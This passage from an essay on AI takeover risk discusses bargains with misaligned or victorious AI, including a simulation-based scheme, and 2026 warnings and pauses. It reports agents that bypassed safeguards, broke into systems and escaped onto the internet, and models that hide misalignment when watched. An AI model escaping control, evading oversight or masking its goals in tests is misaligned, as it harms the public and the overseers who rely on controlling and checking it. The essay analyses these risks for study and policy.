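For comparison, Tarsney estimates that $1 million spent on vitamin A supplements in poor countries saves about 333 lives, which comes to 10,000 years at 30 healthy years per life. If the delay project also costs $1 million, the supplements seem slightly better. But if everyone will die in ten years anyway, each life saved gains at most ten years, so the supplements are worth no more than about 3,300 life-years and the delay project is better. This calculation requires no assumption about the far future. It is hard, though, to estimate the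 chance of causing the delay, which could easily be far below one in a million, and to make sure that the delay doesn't just help a more reckless developer catch up.

People might also survive the takeover. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has estimated a chance of about 50% that a takeover would kill billions. An AI might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a result of turning the whole Earth into a factory. If sparing people barely interfered with its other goals, even a slight reason to spare them could be enough.

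The amount of suffering could also vary enormously. Researchers who work on *suffering risks* study how the future could contain suffering on a vast scale. AI systems might create large numbers of simulated minds that can feel pain, or threaten to torture such minds to extort concessions from one another. One proposal is to make these outcomes less likely even if alignment fails, for instance by keeping cruel or vindictive goals out of training or designing systems so that others gain nothing by threatening them.

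Such work could still be valuable even if takeover were certain. But it is highly speculative, because it requires predicting how AI systems will behave after their makers have failed to control their goals. Keeping out a few terrible goals may be easier than instilling exactly the right ones, but nobody has shown that it is.

The successor systems' values would matter too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase "Disneyland with no children" for a future civilisation that keeps growing although nobody in it is conscious. An AI civilisation full of beings who enjoyed their lives would seem much better, but it is hard to aim for one without knowing which AI systems, if any, can be conscious.

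Deals with AI systems could affect several of these variables. A developer might offer a misaligned system computing power, or a promise never to delete it, if it reveals its real goals and does not resist correction. The developer has to make the offer while people still hold something the system can't take. The system also has to believe the promise, which may be difficult if developers have often deceived it in tests. The developer, in turn, has to be able to check that the system has kept its side. Developers can try this with current systems, so it is less speculative than much work on suffering risks. But a deal appeals mainly to an AI that is unsure whether it could win without one.

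### A bargain with an AI that has already won

David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a bargain that might work even after a takeover. The conquered people would have nothing left to offer, so the AI's reward would come from another civilisation like ours that had aligned its superintelligence and settled a large part of the universe.

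This civilisation would simulate many societies that are about to build AGI, accurately enough that a newly powerful AI inside one couldn't tell it from the real world. The simulators would wait for an unaligned AI to take over and then watch what it did. The AI would pass if it prevented the creation of other dangerous AIs, left people free and permanently changed its own code so that it would never harm them. The simulators would then reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. An AI that harmed people, or investigated whether its world was simulated before it had changed its code in this way, would get at most a computer to run on.

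An AI that took over the real Earth wouldn't know whether it was in such a simulation. By sparing humanity, it would lose one planet if its world was real and gain ten if its world was simulated. If it cared only about how many planets it could turn into something such as paperclips, it should spare humanity whenever it put the probability of being simulated this way above one in eleven.

The simulators can raise this probability by running more simulations, but then they have to give planets to more AIs. Suppose a share *s* of civilisations like ours succeed and a share *f* fail, and each success runs *N* simulations and gives the AI *R* planets for each one. The AI gains by sparing humanity if *s* × *N* × *R* is greater than *f* × 1, so each successful civilisation has to give away more than *f*/*s* planets in total. That threshold is four planets if 20% of civilisations succeed and 99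 if 1% do, which would be trivial for a civilisation that owned many galaxies.

Nate Soares of MIRI had already argued in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that such reasoning would not save humanity. In comments on the essay, he discussed a version close to Matolcsi's and conceded that it might work. Matolcsi quotes his objections and answers them.

Soares suspects that success is much rarer than an ordinary degree of belief would suggest, because nearly all the histories branching from the present may end the same way. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, *f*/*s* would be about 4 × 10²². The figures Matolcsi uses imply about 15 billion reachable galaxies. At 100 billion stars each, a successful civilisation would have to give up about 25 planets for every star in reach. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are nearly this bad. He also argues that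 the planets could come from any civilisation similar enough to ours to make the same offer, including one whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago.

Soares also objects that the survivors wouldn't know what to offer, since one failed world might produce an AI that wants paperclips and another an AI that wants giant gold obelisks. Simulation solves much of this problem, because the simulators can observe what each AI wants before they give it anything.

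Soares also doubts that the survivors would choose to contribute, since he expects one large flourishing universe to be worth more than two smaller ones. Matolcsi replies that many people would give up a few distant planets to save their friends and their friends' children in a less fortunate world. Only some of them would have to contribute, and he has promised to do so himself if he gets the chance.

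A harder objection is that the AI has no particular reason to think its simulators, if it has any, would reward kindness to humans. The inequality includes only simulators who would. Others might reward something incompatible with sparing people, and if the AI thought them equally likely, the incentives could cancel out. Matolcsi argues that friendly descendants of a species like ours are an especially natural guess about who would simulate Earth at this moment. He admits that an AI might think of so many other possibilities that it ignored them all and did what it wanted.

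The AI might also lose more than one planet by sparing people, because keeping Earth habitable could delay its expansion into space. Toby Ord has calculated that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Matolcsi raises the figure to at most one part in a hundred million to allow for competing aliens, and he thinks people would readily offer ten times as much.

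In a similar bargain, an AI that wanted only to survive might agree to hand power to an aligned successor that protected it. If an AI wanted to do something atrocious, the simulators could reward it for giving up the worst of its plans, though Matolcsi acknowledges that some goals may allow no acceptable compromise.

Even a successful bargain could come too late to save billions of people. An AI in a hurry might use weapons of mass destruction to win, and losing a few planets from its reward would hardly deter it. It might also dismiss the simulation argument. Matolcsi still wants people to prevent a takeover by ordinary means. He concludes only that nobody should be more than 80% confident that AI will kill literally everyone, unless they can explain why his argument fails.

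His proposal is the most speculative of those discussed here, since no one can test how a superintelligence would respond to it. It requires little of people today, mainly that some of them publicly promise compensation. If alignment fails in our world, they will never be able to keep that promise. Making it could then help only by giving the AI evidence that people in luckier civilisations made the same promise and are keeping it.

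A point of no return therefore always applies to a particular outcome. A campaigner might have lost nearly all her influence over whether a takeover happens, but still have some over when it happens or whether anyone survives. But almost any catastrophe leaves something undecided, so saying "it is never too late" can be as uninformative as saying "it is too late" unless the speaker specifies what can still change.

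## Whether the point has passed, and whether anyone could tell

Most of the public warnings from the autumn of 2026 are about people losing control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Nearly all the warnings call for action soon, which makes sense only if action can still help, so they are poor evidence that the point of no return has already passed.

### The deadlines of 2026

Geoffrey Hinton's deadline for the US Congress is the best known. He gave a closed briefing at the Capitol on 16 September, according to Fourlis (2026) in *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* quotes his estimate of how long lawmakers had as "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year". He told reporters that AI was going to get out of control "unless we do something". His reasons were that many researchers now expect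 superintelligence within a few years, and that AI has begun to design better AI. Neither reason is precise enough to support an estimate of a year, so the figure is best read as a rough judgement.

Four days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published his own warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He also thought that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might be able to create lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, paraphrased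 this for the Associated Press as a swarm that might take over the internet. Amodei's six to twelve months is a forecast of when a disaster becomes possible. That need not coincide with a point of no return, because people could recover from a disaster of that size, and it might make them readier to regulate.

Alexandr Wang's post of 22 November is vaguer still. It says that what humanity does over the next year will have great consequences. Common Dreams reported it as a warning about a "point of no return", but that phrase is the outlet's own. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that he wrote the next day that "this path is not inevitable". In TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he says a good future probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path". The statistician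 Will Fithian replied that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so.

Paul Christiano gives a better reason for acting early in three lectures from November, presented in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He thinks a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at around 50%. He would probably slow down now, because developers and governments need time to build the security and institutions that would let them slow down sharply later. On this view, they need to prepare well before the last point at which they could still stop in time.

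The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", as ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports. He was relying on a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), the government body that tests advanced models. The institute wrote that it believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a compact at their summit in November 2027, about two months after Hinton's year would run out, though he admitted that the world couldn't wait that long to act.

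### Who says it is already too late

Hardly anyone says outright that the point has passed, and the people who have come closest are still campaigning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote on 1 April 2022 that survival was unattainable and that people should aim to die with more dignity. Because it was April Fools' Day, readers were unsure how literally to take him. By September 2026 he was asking for "all hands on deck" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), where the three gave away a thousand copies of the book of that name "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". Nate Soares (So8res), also of MIRI, regards alignment as an engineering problem that people can solve given enough time, according to DT Next's *Loss of control*, and he wants a global agreement to slow down.

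Garton Ash (2026) recalls in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* that Hinton told an interviewer in 2023 that his intuition was "we're toast". Hinton has since put the probability of extinction at 50%, because he hasn't "got a clue how to estimate the real number". Both remarks concern the size of the risk and leave open how much anyone can do about it. Three years after the interview, Hinton was in Washington asking for laws.

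David Dalrymple, who directs research at the British funding agency ARIA, made a narrower claim in January 2026 in Antena 3's *Omenirea e într-o cursă contracronometru cu AI. Avertisment sumbru*. He thinks the science needed to guarantee that advanced AI systems are reliable is unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure, but that people might still manage to control the systems and limit the harm. This is more useful than "it is too late" because it separates a measure that is probably out of reach from one that may still be possible.

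Campaigners also disagree about which measures would work. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction, and that only a worldwide ban on superintelligence can prevent it. If he is right, even many successful pauses would not show that people can still prevent extinction, because that would require them to agree on a ban.

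Others reject the premise. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, says "There is no risk superintelligence is coming" and locates the danger in the authoritarian people who control the technology. Lovely reports in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* that David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, then advisers to President Trump, dismissed the predictions of doom as wrong, though they spoke after the disappointing launch of GPT-5 and before the break-ins of 2026. Jensen Huang has called talk of AI ending humanity nonsense, but when he testified to Congress he mostly said that he didn't know or recall things, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI #197*. If superintelligence isn't coming, nobody has passed the point of no return for losing control to it. The danger Prescod-Weinstein describes could still have a point of no return, since a small group of people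 might use much weaker AI to make its power permanent.

### Which options are still open

People at the leading companies can evidently still halt work on their own models. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed safeguards and got onto the internet. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports both decisions. It also reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait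 of 60 to 90 days.

Governments have options too. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would require developers to keep the technical means to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems, according to Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, and Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill in the British parliament on 8 September. California and New York already have laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In September, heads of state jointly called for control of such models. Brakel responded in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) by urging immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

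A bill shows that some legislators want to act, but not that they can win a vote. The voluntary accord that the leading American companies signed with the White House is also weak evidence, because a company can break it without penalty. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has accepted a limit on what it builds. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leadership dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". Trump's answer shows that he doesn't want to stop the race, not that the US government has lost the ability to stop it, and a president can change his mind or leave office.

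The clearest sign that options are closing is the amount of AI research now done by AI systems. Inc. Russia reports the following figures from the AI Security Institute's letter. Anthropic's model, Claude, did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher now manages agents that do almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

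The institute thinks that even partial automation is dangerous. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give some of the checking to other AI systems, and mistakes that slip through may affect the next generation of models. A company could still switch everything off, but its staff would be less and less able to tell when they should. The institute is cautious about how far the trend will go, because it could be slowed by shortages of computing power and training data or by the systems' inability to interpret ambiguous results, and because many of the figures come from the companies themselves.

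Agents have also got past limits people set for them. Christiano thinks the July break-in at Hugging Face went almost the way an attempted takeover would, except mainly that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and didn't aim to take over completely. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, describes a milder case in LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*, in which an OpenAI agent looking for figures on medicine spending found a way round the restrictions on an Australian government website. People contained the agents in both cases, though nobody at OpenAI noticed the ones at Hugging Face for days.

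Competition limits what each company can achieve by holding back. Google released four of its Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted article whose count should be treated with some caution. OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September but had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies might choose not to release what they develop (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but it does much less to reduce the risk that the company itself loses control of the model or uses it to build the next one.

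On this evidence, it seems much too early to say that governments have passed their point of no return. They can still find the companies, the staff and the data centers, and no AI system is known to be able to resist a shutdown by a determined state. A single company is in a worse position, because its rivals can undo much of what it achieves by stopping.

### How much a pause should change one's mind

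Suppose a campaigner gives a probability of 50% to the claim that humanity has passed the point of no return. She thinks a leading company would have had a 20% chance of pausing its training this autumn if the point had passed, and a 40% chance if it hadn't. Before seeing what happens, she should therefore give these probabilities to the four possible combinations:

| | A company pauses | No company pauses |
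|---|---|---|
| The point has passed | 10% | 40% |
| The point has not passed | 20% | 30% |

When a company does pause, only the middle column still applies. That column totals 30%, and the point has passed in 10% of all cases, so her new degree of belief that it has passed is 10/30, or 33%. This is *Bayes' rule*. For a given starting belief, the answer depends only on how many times more likely the pause was in one case than in the other, so chances of 2% and 4% would also have given 33%.

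If nobody had paused, she should have put the chance that the point of no return had passed at 57%, because it has passed in 40 of the 70 points in the table's last column. If a pause lowers her estimate, the lack of one must raise it, though often by less.

The example assumes that a pause is twice as likely if the point hasn't passed, which is doubtful. Anthropic wants the extra weeks to protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment, and a company would want to do that whether or not humanity could still avoid a takeover. OpenAI stopped after a security failure that would have worried its managers in either case. Some of Amodei's critics suspect him of marketing before Anthropic sells shares to the public, a motive unrelated to how much influence people have left. If the chance of a pause were 36% if the point has passed and 40% if it hasn't, the campaigner's estimate that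 it has passed would fall only from 50% to 47%.

The delay is also short compared with the time Amodei thinks alignment needs. He calls the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he also wants an extra year or two for alignment, and six weeks is between 6% and 12% of that. The delay can therefore set Anthropic back and still do little to meet that need. Twelve days before he announced it, public figures condemned the company in Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also points out that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while trying to set an example of caution, and so encourages others to race too. He grants that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the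 company, but says that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

The two companies' pauses aren't independent evidence. Both companies saw the same break-ins over the summer and faced the same public alarm, so once one has paused, the second pause is weaker evidence than the first. The campaigner's estimate that the point has passed should therefore stay above 20%, the figure she would reach if the pauses were independent and each were twice as likely when the point hasn't passed.

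She would learn much more from an event that would be very difficult if the point of no return had passed. An agreement by all the leading American and Chinese companies to stop at a certain level, with inspectors who could check, might be ten times as likely if the point hasn't passed as if it has. Seeing one would lower her probability that it has passed from 50% to 9%. Such an agreement would be informative because competition is one of the main things that might have made it too late. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, so its pause is weak evidence about whether rivals can restrain one another.

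She also has to be clear about whose influence she is estimating. A pause is good evidence that a chief executive can delay a training run, but it is evidence of campaigners' influence only if they helped bring it about. Anthropic describes its delay as its own decision.

### Why there may be nothing to see

Nobody can observe a group's influence directly, because people see only what follows from the action it takes, not what would have followed from a different one. In the invented country described earlier, the legislature loses most of its influence between year 4 and year 8. During those years its members can keep holding hearings and passing laws, and the chamber may look the same even after its laws can no longer change the outcome.

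The decisive facts may also be known only inside a company. The AI Security Institute's letter notes that developers increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Governments and independent researchers could therefore learn what these systems can do long after the information would have been useful. A model's escape or theft might be obvious, but its covert influence on the training of its successors would not be.

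Testing may not help much. An OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models have become so good at recognising when people are watching them that "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not". If aligned and misaligned models both pass a test 95% of the time, a pass is no evidence that a model is aligned. The researcher also says that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how models would behave if people couldn't constrain them. That may be too strong, because developers can also study a model's internal workings, which it might not be able to disguise as well as it disguises its behaviour. But as long as nobody can read a model's goals reliably, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that control is secure.

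The companies and their critics also disagree about what to measure. OpenAI proposes setting limits on AI systems based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories would struggle to compare their scores and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reports. Outsiders can't check the scores OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code. Recursive self-improvement is just as hard to identify. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how anyone could distinguish it from routine AI development, in which programmers have long used software to write software.

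Some people expect a disaster to provide the sign. According to a paper from Chatham House, a British think tank, governments will coordinate on AI only after a major crisis. Garton Ash fears that even an AI equivalent of Hiroshima would not bring countries together. If he is right, a group that plans to push its draft law through after a frightening accident has less influence than it believes. A disaster large enough to convince everyone might also end people's control.

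People who expect no visible sign that the point of no return is near should not plan to wait for one, because they can't tell when it will be too late to act. But they can often observe whether the conditions for a particular measure still hold. A shutdown order requires data centers that officials can find. An agreement between companies requires few enough companies to negotiate, and outside inspection requires that inspectors get access before a developer starts using a model internally. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and the AI Security Institute plans to publish draft standards for monitoring models and for openness about automated research. Both steps would make the loss of some conditions visible sooner, but the standards are voluntary, and for now outsiders often can't check whether developers keep to the limits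 they set themselves.

### Earlier last chances

Climate policy has a long record of such deadlines. In 1989 Noel Brown of the UN Environment Programme said governments had ten years to solve the greenhouse effect before it went beyond human control. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the UN's climate panel, said in 2007 that if there was no action before 2012, "that's too late". In 2018 the panel reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030, which many newspapers described as a twelve-year deadline to save the planet.

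The last date for preventing a disaster can come before the disaster itself. People often miss this when they mock the older deadlines because the dates passed and the world is still here. Brown said that by 2000 it would be too late to save coastal nations, so their survival in 2001 couldn't have refuted him.

Later events count against the strongest versions. Global emissions kept rising after 2000 and after 2012, but policy, cheap solar power and the Paris agreement of 2015 still lowered the warming that forecasters expect by 2100, so governments had evidently kept a good deal of influence over how hot the planet gets. They seem to have lost nearly all chance of preventing warming from ever exceeding 1.5°C. The deadlines were therefore roughly right about that specific limit but wrong about the climate as a whole, as with European rule over the colonies.

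AI may leave less room for recovery than climate change. A government that misses one climate target can aim for the next, because every tenth of a degree of warming makes some difference. An AI takeover has fewer intermediate stages, and people who have lost control can't count on getting to try again with a less ambitious goal.

In October 2024 Anthropic urged governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months, warning that the window for preventing the risks in advance was closing fast. When that period ended in April 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive AI law. That summer AI agents broke into other companies' systems, so the deadline may have been about right for preventing the first serious incidents. But by November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was again proposing principles for legislation, so he evidently still thinks laws can reduce the larger risks.

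A forecast of an event is easier to check than Hinton's one-year deadline. Jen Easterly, the former head of the US cybersecurity agency, had said by August that she expected a very significant event affecting American critical infrastructure, probably within four to six months. By the end of February 2027, people will know whether that happened. If Congress has passed nothing by the autumn of 2027 and people are still in control, Hinton may have been wrong about the deadline, or he may have been right and the consequences may not have arrived yet.

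## Whether one person's effort can change a large outcome

Suppose Hinton is right that Congress has about a year to act, and that a good law passed in that time would greatly lower the risk. A constituent who believes this may still doubt that her letter to a representative is worth sending, because she is only one person among many. She would have the same doubt even if Congress had fifty years.

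### The inefficacy argument

Philosophers call this doubt the *inefficacy* argument. Many pressing problems have the form it describes, as Venkatesh, in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, observes. Many people together produce a good or bad outcome, though each of their actions seems to make no difference to it. For the constituent, the argument goes like this:

1. Whether Congress passes the law depends on what a very large number of people do.
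2. Her letter is one contribution among them.
3. Without her letter, Congress would do the same thing.
4. An action makes a difference only if the outcome would have been different without it.
5. So her letter makes no difference.

The argument depends almost entirely on its third premise, which doesn't follow from the first two. If the House of Representatives passes a bill by 218 votes to 217, each of the 218 votes is one among many, but the bill would have failed if any one of them had been missing. Each of those votes is *pivotal*, meaning the result would have been different without it. If the bill passes by 300 to 135, no single vote is pivotal.

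In chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit rejected the idea that each member of a group gets an equal share of the credit for its result, so that each of 1,000 campaigners who together save a million lives is credited with 1,000. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) gives a short version of the reason. Suppose five people save 25 lives together when four would have been enough. With equal shares, each rescuer is credited with five lives, so it would seem wrong for one of them to leave and save a single stranger elsewhere. But if she leaves, 26 people live instead of 25. So even if Wiblin is right that the public as a whole has an enormous effect on AI, dividing that effect by the number of people doesn't show what any one person's letter does.

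### A small chance of a large effect

Parfit replied that the third premise is usually very likely but not certain, and that it is a mistake to ignore a tiny chance of affecting a great many people. Kagan, who says his paper owes much to Parfit's chapter, develops this reply with an example about buying chicken.

A butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on his orders. But a customer who has no idea how many chickens other people will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of causing him to order another crate, so her expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. The size of the crate doesn't change this, because with crates of 100 she would have a 1 in 100 chance of adding 100 chickens.

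Kagan points out that a customer's purchase changes the number of crates ordered only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, and in that case every customer is pivotal, not just the 25th. If exactly 50 people buy a chicken, all 50 are pivotal, because 49 sales would have led to one new crate instead of two. If 67 people do, none of them is pivotal, not even the one who bought the 50th chicken, because 66 sales would also have led to two crates. Kagan concedes that a customer who knew for certain that 66 others were buying would have no expected effect on the orders, apart from any example she set.

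Some harms don't seem to have a trigger. Kagan adapts a case of Parfit's in which a thousand people each flip a switch on a torture machine. Each switch increases the current too little for the victim to notice, but together they cause agony. Kagan argues that this is impossible as described. The victim will say he is in no pain when all the switches are off and in pain when they are all on, so his answer must change at some switch, and that switch makes a difference he can feel. Julia Nefsky replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that this doesn't follow. The point where pain begins may be vague, so his answer could change at some switch even if he feels the same before and after it.

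Nefsky's objection matters less for most campaigns about AI, because they aim at yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a legislature passes a bill or a laboratory starts a training run. The gradual disempowerment described earlier may be closer to the torture machine, since no single job handed to an AI system takes away people's control by itself.

### Buffers

The other main objection accepts that triggers exist but denies that the chance of setting one off is as high as Kagan thinks. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, imagines Richard, who sells very cheap paper T-shirts. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of every month, and for many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. A neighbour burns the rest in his stove. If Richard sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month.

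By Kagan's reasoning, a customer might expect a 1 in 5,000 chance of adding 5,000 shirts, or one shirt on average. But a customer who knows the sales figures can see that this month's total will almost certainly not be exactly 18,001. The unsold shirts act as a *buffer* that absorbs small changes in demand before they affect production. Budolfson thinks real supply chains are full of buffers. Supermarkets throw some meat away or sell it for dog food, and American ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford to, even if the price changes slightly.

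Allan Gibbard, whom Budolfson quotes, pointed out that the combined effect of many acts is the sum of the effects each has when added to the ones before it. So if thousands of extra sales lead Richard to print thousands of extra shirts, at least one of those sales must have had a large effect. But this doesn't give a customer reason to expect a large effect from buying a shirt in an ordinary month, when sales are thousands short of triggering the extra printing.

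A buffer that makes one purchase useless usually makes a hundred purchases useless too. Similarly, if representatives respond only to at least 50,000 letters and a campaign can produce 2,000, the campaign is too small, and a constituent would do better to recruit people or find a measure that needs less support.

### A petition with an unknown threshold

Imagine that an AI company will change course if enough of its employees sign a petition, and that the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000. With 399 signatures, there is a 39.9% chance that the company changes course. The 400th raises this to 40%, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being pivotal. The same is true of every other signature, as long as no more than 1,000 people sign.

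If the change of course would lower the probability that AI kills eight billion people by 1 in 10,000, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation, and each employee's signature would save 800. Even if this estimate is a hundred times too high, each signature would still save eight lives in expectation.

The chance is very different if people know the threshold and can predict the turnout. Suppose the number of employees who sign follows a normal distribution with a mean of about 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100.

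| Signatures needed | Chance that one signature is pivotal |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 250 |
| 1,200 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1,500 | 1 in 67 million |

In the last row, a signature saves about a hundredth of a life in expectation. In the first row, it saves 3,200 lives, four times as many as when the threshold was unknown. Budolfson is right that information about thresholds can make one person's chance far smaller than the average effect suggests, but it can also make that chance larger. Campaigners therefore have a reason to look for close decisions.

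The figure of 1 in 67 million also depends on a very reliable forecast. If an employee thinks there is a 5% chance that the forecast is badly wrong and the total could be anything up to 10,000, her chance of being pivotal is at least 1 in 200,000, more than 300 times higher. Richard's customers had years of steady sales to go by, but hardly anyone has comparable records of how many signatures it takes to change an AI company's decision, so chances as small as the one in the last row are seldom believable. It may also be that no number of signatures would be enough. If she thinks that is 90% likely, the original 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 10,000.

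### How hopelessness can make itself true

The number of people who sign also depends on what they expect of one another. Suppose each of ten laboratories can pause or carry on. If all ten pause, each gains 5. A laboratory that pauses while at least one other carries on loses 1, and a laboratory that carries on in a failed attempt gains and loses nothing. If *p* is the probability that the other nine all pause, the expected value of pausing is

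5*p* − (1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 1

which is positive only if *p* is above one in six. If every laboratory puts *p* at 10%, pausing is worth −0.4, so they all carry on, and each concludes that it was right about the others. If every laboratory puts *p* at 30%, pausing is worth 0.8 and all ten pause. The danger and the payoffs are the same in both cases.

Pausing is worthwhile for a laboratory only if the chance that all nine others will pause is at least one in six. If each of the nine has an 80% probability of pausing, independently of the rest, that chance is only 13%. Each would need a probability of about 82% for the chance to reach one in six. Laboratories that reason alike may also choose alike, which would raise the chance that all nine pause.

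Coxon described this kind of expectation in his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks but feel they have to build the technology themselves because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. If several companies think this about one another, each gives the others reason to distrust it.

If a laboratory would gain 8 by racing while everyone else paused, but only 5 by joining the pause, greater trust would not be enough. It would keep racing even if it were certain that the others would stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI race as this kind of problem, a *prisoner's dilemma*. The laboratories would need a penalty of more than 3 for breaking the pause, and a way to detect who had broken it. If the payoffs are as in the first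 example, they can instead promise to pause only once all ten have agreed and inspectors have confirmed that they are ready. A laboratory then loses nothing if the attempt fails, so the attempt is worth making at any *p* above zero.

Pessimism can be self-fulfilling only when the outcome depends on what people expect. If alignment needs twenty years of research, confidence won't shorten that time, though it may attract more researchers. The example also doesn't favour optimism in general, because a laboratory that raises its estimate to 50% when the real chance is 5% pauses alone and loses 1.

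### Experiments on gloomy messages

Much of the evidence on whether gloomy messages make people do less comes from research on climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries, randomly assigning each person to one intervention or to a control group. An intervention that presented facts about climate change in a "doom and gloom" style increased people's willingness to share information about climate change by 12.1%, more than any other. Other interventions produced the largest increases in belief in climate change (2.3%) and support for climate policies (2.6%).

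The researchers also measured effort with a tedious task. Participants could search pages of numbers for certain combinations, and each page they completed paid for planting a real tree. None of the interventions made people do more of this work, and several, including the gloomy one, made them do less.

This fits the idea that alarming messages spread easily but don't lead people to do much work. It is weaker evidence about hopelessness, because facts can be frightening without implying that nothing can be done. Participants who had already done an extra task may also just have been tired.

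An older study by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), comes closer to testing hopelessness. They gave 97 students an article on global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Among students who strongly believed that the world is just, the frightening ending increased scepticism about global warming and the hopeful ending reduced it. In a second experiment, the researchers prompted some of the 45 participants to think of the world as just. After watching frightening videos, these participants were less willing to reduce their own emissions. Both samples are small, and the first experiment measured belief rather than action.

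Hopeful messages can backfire too. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found in *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016) that good news about progress on emissions left people less worried than bad news did, and so less motivated to help. That news told people that others were already solving the problem, which is different from telling them that it can be solved.

These results apply to AI only loosely. The participants were mostly members of the public who saw one message and had a few minutes to respond, whereas someone who works on AI may read predictions of doom for years before deciding whether to resign. Most people also know some way to help with climate change, such as using less energy, but many wouldn't know how to help with AI. The experiments give campaigners reason to suggest something useful to do whenever they describe the danger, but they don't establish that honest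 pessimism stops experts from working.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

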